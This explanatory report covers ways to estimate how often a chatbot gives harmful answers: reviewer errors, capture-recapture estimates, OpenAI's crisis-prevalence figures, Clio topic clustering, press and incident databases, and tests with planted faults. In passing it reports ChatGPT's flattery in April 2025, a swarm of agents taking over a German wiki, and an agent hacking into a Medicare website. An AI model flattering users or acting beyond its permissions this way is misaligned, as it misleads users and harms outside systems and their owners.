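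Reviewers' errors can also badly distort the result. If they wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, they will add about ten false cases in a sample of 10,000, nearly as many as the 12 they found. A second reviewer should therefore check every conversation that the first marks as harmful. Missed cases are harder to correct. A reviewer with no medical training may overlook a wrong dose just as the user did, so a pharmacist should read the conversations about medicines and a lawyer the ones about tenancy disputes.

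Reviewers also see only the text. They can judge whether advice was dangerous, but usually not whether the user followed it.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping sources

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. A company can estimate the number of harmful conversations in a similar way, by checking how many of those found by a classifier were also reported by users.

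In the same month, staff confirm 400 harmful conversations that users reported and 900 that the classifier found. Thirty appear on both lists. Users therefore reported 30 of the classifier's 900 cases, or 3.3%. If they reported the same share of all harmful conversations, their 400 reports are 3.3% of the total:

estimated total = 400 × 900 ÷ 30 = 12,000

The two lists together contain only 1,270 different conversations (400 + 900 − 30), so about 10,700 remain undiscovered. The implied recall of 3.3% is close to the upper limit of about 4% for BlenderBot.

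Because the overlap is only 30, the estimate again has a wide range of uncertainty due to chance, roughly 8,500 to 18,000. The estimate also depends on matching the lists correctly. If staff overlook half of the matches, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate doubles to 24,000.

#### When the sources are not independent

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the classifier is equally likely to find a harmful conversation whether or not a user reported it. This is often false, because users and classifiers both notice obvious harm more easily. The next table has the same 12,000 harmful conversations and the same totals for each source, but splits the conversations into two kinds of harm, one easier to spot than the other.

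| Kind of harm | True number | Users report | Classifier finds | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2,000 | 300 | 800 | 120 |
| Subtle errors | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 12,000 | 400 | 900 | 121 |

Applying the formula to the totals gives 400 × 900 ÷ 121, or about 3,000, which is a quarter of the true number. Separate calculations for each kind of harm give the right answers of 2,000 and 10,000. Staff should therefore estimate different kinds of harm separately where they can. The estimate for subtle errors would still be very unreliable because it rests on a single match, and a second match would halve it.

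Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the classifier blocks an answer before the user sees it, the user can't report it, so the overlap is too small. Of the answers the classifier flags, the company should count only those that reached the user.

Separate estimates don't help with harm that neither source can detect. Suppose the chatbot gave believable but dangerous advice in another 5,000 conversations, users trusted it, and the classifier had no category for it. The true total would be 17,000, but the lists would still contain 400, 900 and 30 cases, so the estimate would stay at 12,000. It would also miss a crisis that the user doesn't report and the classifier underrates.

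A random audit is a partial check because it does not depend on a user or a classifier picking out the conversation. In this example, both methods give an estimate of about 12,000. If the audit had given an estimate of 40,000, the company would have strong reason to suspect that its two lists were missing the same conversations.

### What OpenAI measured without user reports

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. It based them on its own analysis of conversations, so they do not depend on users reporting anything.

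| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

This means that about 1,500 of every million weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The categories overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

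OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, and outside experts in mental health and safety reviewed the definitions. It then used a detection system to find matching conversations. The company calls the results an initial analysis that may "change materially" as its methods improve.

OpenAI acknowledges that, with cases this rare, false alarms can outnumber correct finds, as they can for content filters. An invented detector shows how much this matters. Among a million users, 1,500 show signs of suicidal planning. The detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

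- It correctly flags 1,350 people.
- It wrongly flags about 1,000 people.
- The raw count is about 2,350, or 0.235% of users, which is over half again as high as the true 0.15%.

A company that knows how often its detector errs can correct the count:

prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of true cases found − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.235% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.15%. If the company believed the false alarm rate was 0.05% instead of 0.1%, it would get about 0.21%, so an error of one user in 2,000 would raise the estimate by more than a third. OpenAI explains the trade-off between precision and recall but gives no values for either, and doesn't mention whether it corrected its figures this way. Readers therefore can't tell how far off the figures might be, and nobody can repeat the measurement without access to the conversations.

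A more basic limitation is that the table counts people in distress, not harmful answers. OpenAI estimates that its latest update reduced by 65% the rate of answers that fell short of its guidelines in conversations about suicide and self-harm. As with the improvement to its moderation model, OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so outsiders can't tell how many people still get a bad answer.

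OpenAI's test results can't fill this gap. The new model met the guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI warns in an addendum to GPT-5's documentation that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use.

Clinicians who judged whether the chatbot's responses were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. With only two possible verdicts, people guessing at random would agree at least half the time. An estimate of how many answers in these conversations were harmful would therefore depend partly on which clinicians the company asked.

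Despite these weaknesses, the figures are useful to someone running a reporting channel. A company that has a million weekly users and receives four reports a week about conversations on suicide should not conclude that such conversations are rare. It should have clinicians read a random sample of the conversations that the detector found, which would also let it estimate the rate of bad answers, which the figures lack.

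### Grouping conversations by topic

A detector finds only the kinds of harm that somebody has defined. Anthropic built a system called Clio partly to discover uses of Claude that nobody had thought to look for. According to Dai and colleagues, Clio sorts a fixed batch of conversations into groups using k-means clustering, and Claude then labels each group.

K-means clustering works on numbers, so software first represents each conversation as a point, with similar conversations close together. The method then proceeds as follows:

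1. Choose how many groups to make, and place that many centres among the points.
2. Assign each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the conversations assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

A group of conversations labelled "asking whether to stop prescribed medication" might surprise a safety team that had received no reports on the subject. The team could then audit a sample of that group, which would probably contain more harmful advice than a sample from the whole service.

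Topic groups don't show which answers were wrong. A conversation that gives the right dose of a medicine and one that gives the wrong dose have nearly identical wording, so they will probably land in the same group. Too few groups can also hide rare errors. If the company sorts ten million conversations into 5,000 groups, the average group holds 2,000, and 40 conversations in which the chatbot confuses two medicines will be lost in a larger group about prescriptions. Because Clio works on a fixed batch of conversations, the company has to run it again to see whether a topic is growing.

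Grouping chats protects privacy better than having staff browse them, but only up to a point. Anthropic designed Clio to show analysts descriptions of groups instead of individual conversations, and to leave out very small groups. A label such as "requests about a rare blood disease in a village" could identify someone if the group contained only three people. Leaving out small groups prevents this, but it also hides harm that affects only a few users. Grouping also still requires processing conversations, including ones that users expected to stay private. Staff eventually need to read some of these conversations to investigate harm, so the company should restrict who may read them and record each time someone does.

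### Looking outside the company

People who never use the feedback form may still complain elsewhere. Each outside source over-represents certain kinds of harm, so a company should treat these complaints as leads to investigate and not as a measure of how common the harm is.

#### Social media and the press

In *Everyday algorithm auditing*, Shen and colleagues studied how ordinary users work together to expose faults in software. One person posts an example, others try the same thing, and their results show whether it was a fluke. Dai and colleagues explain that these users contribute knowledge that a company's testers may lack, such as what counts as an insult in their culture or what a correct answer looks like in their job.

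Social media users are more likely to report faults that are easy to post about, such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Shen and colleagues' study has the same bias, because they chose cases that had already attracted a lot of attention. A company can look beyond the popular posts by searching for its chatbot's name with words such as "dose" or "landlord", and reading posts that hardly anyone shared.

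Journalists can reveal incidents that a company has kept to itself. Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site, and OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards, according to Nolan (2026), who covers technology for Fortune. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. But the press favours dramatic stories about well-known companies, so a wrong answer that costs one tenant a deposit is unlikely to make the news.

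#### Complaints to regulators and lawsuits

Complaints to regulators tend to be more detailed than social media posts, but they come disproportionately from people who know which authority is responsible and can point to a rule the company may have broken. Many harmful answers break no rule, so they are less likely to be reported this way.

Lawsuits mostly concern severe harm to an identifiable person, where a lawyer thinks there is a chance of proving who caused it. A family might sue over a death, but hardly anyone will sue over a week of needless worry about a mole. Lawsuits are also slow, their claims are only allegations until someone has tested the evidence, and a settlement may keep the facts secret. But a court can order a company to hand over conversations and internal messages that no outsider would otherwise see.

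Companies may have to report more themselves in future. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations on cyber risks from AI. One was that officials consider deadlines for reporting incidents, but this did not create a new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Even a rule about agents that break into computers would not cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

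#### Incident databases

Databases that collect news reports reflect what the press chooses to cover. Abraham and colleagues could measure this for self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions.

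The two series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation. The database contained no incidents for more than half of the months, although California recorded at least one collision every month.

Part of the difference is reasonable, since a scraped bumper counts as a collision but doesn't make the news. The database may therefore be a better source on deaths than on collisions in general. For chatbots, no compulsory record of harmful answers exists to compare the database with, so the size of the gap is unknown.

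The number of news reports about an incident does not indicate its importance either. The AI Incident Database listed the Medicare intrusion, in which an agent hacked into a government website, with five news reports attached. It listed the Deloitte report, which allegedly contained false references, with the same number.

### Testing the channel

A company can also test how well its reporting channel works by planting harmful outputs in a separate copy of the chatbot. It gives the copy a few faults, such as mixing up the doses of two medicines that don't exist, so that nobody can act on the mistake. Adults who have agreed to take part use this copy for everyday tasks for two weeks. They know that some answers will be offensive or false, but not which ones. At the end, the company tells them what was wrong.

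The staff who handle reports should know that the company runs such tests, but not which reports belong to one. The organisers record how many participants report each fault, how long the right team takes to read a report, and whether the engineers remove the fault. To check a repair, they repeat the question many times in the test copy. Here are invented results for 100 participants, each of whom saw all three faults.

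| Planted fault | Participants who reported it | Typical time until the right team read a report | Fixed within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obscene insult | 40 | 3 hours | Yes |
| A wrong dose of an invented medicine | 6 | 4 days | Yes |
| Growing agreement with a false belief over 30 messages | 1 | Never | No |

Few people reported the wrong dose, and the reports then waited four days. Faster triage would solve only the delay. To find out why so few people reported the mistake, the organisers should ask the other 94 participants whether they noticed it. If most noticed it but did not bother to report it, a simpler form may help. If most did not notice it, the company will have to rely on audits by people who know about medicines.

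With 100 participants, six reports are compatible with a true reporting rate of about 2% to 13%, so a small change in the next test may be due to chance. The rate among ordinary users is probably lower, because participants know they are looking for faults.

The company should screen out people in distress and must not plant answers that encourage self-harm. To test how it handles a crisis, it can have clinicians play both the user and the chatbot, send a report from that conversation through the normal form, and time how long staff take to respond.
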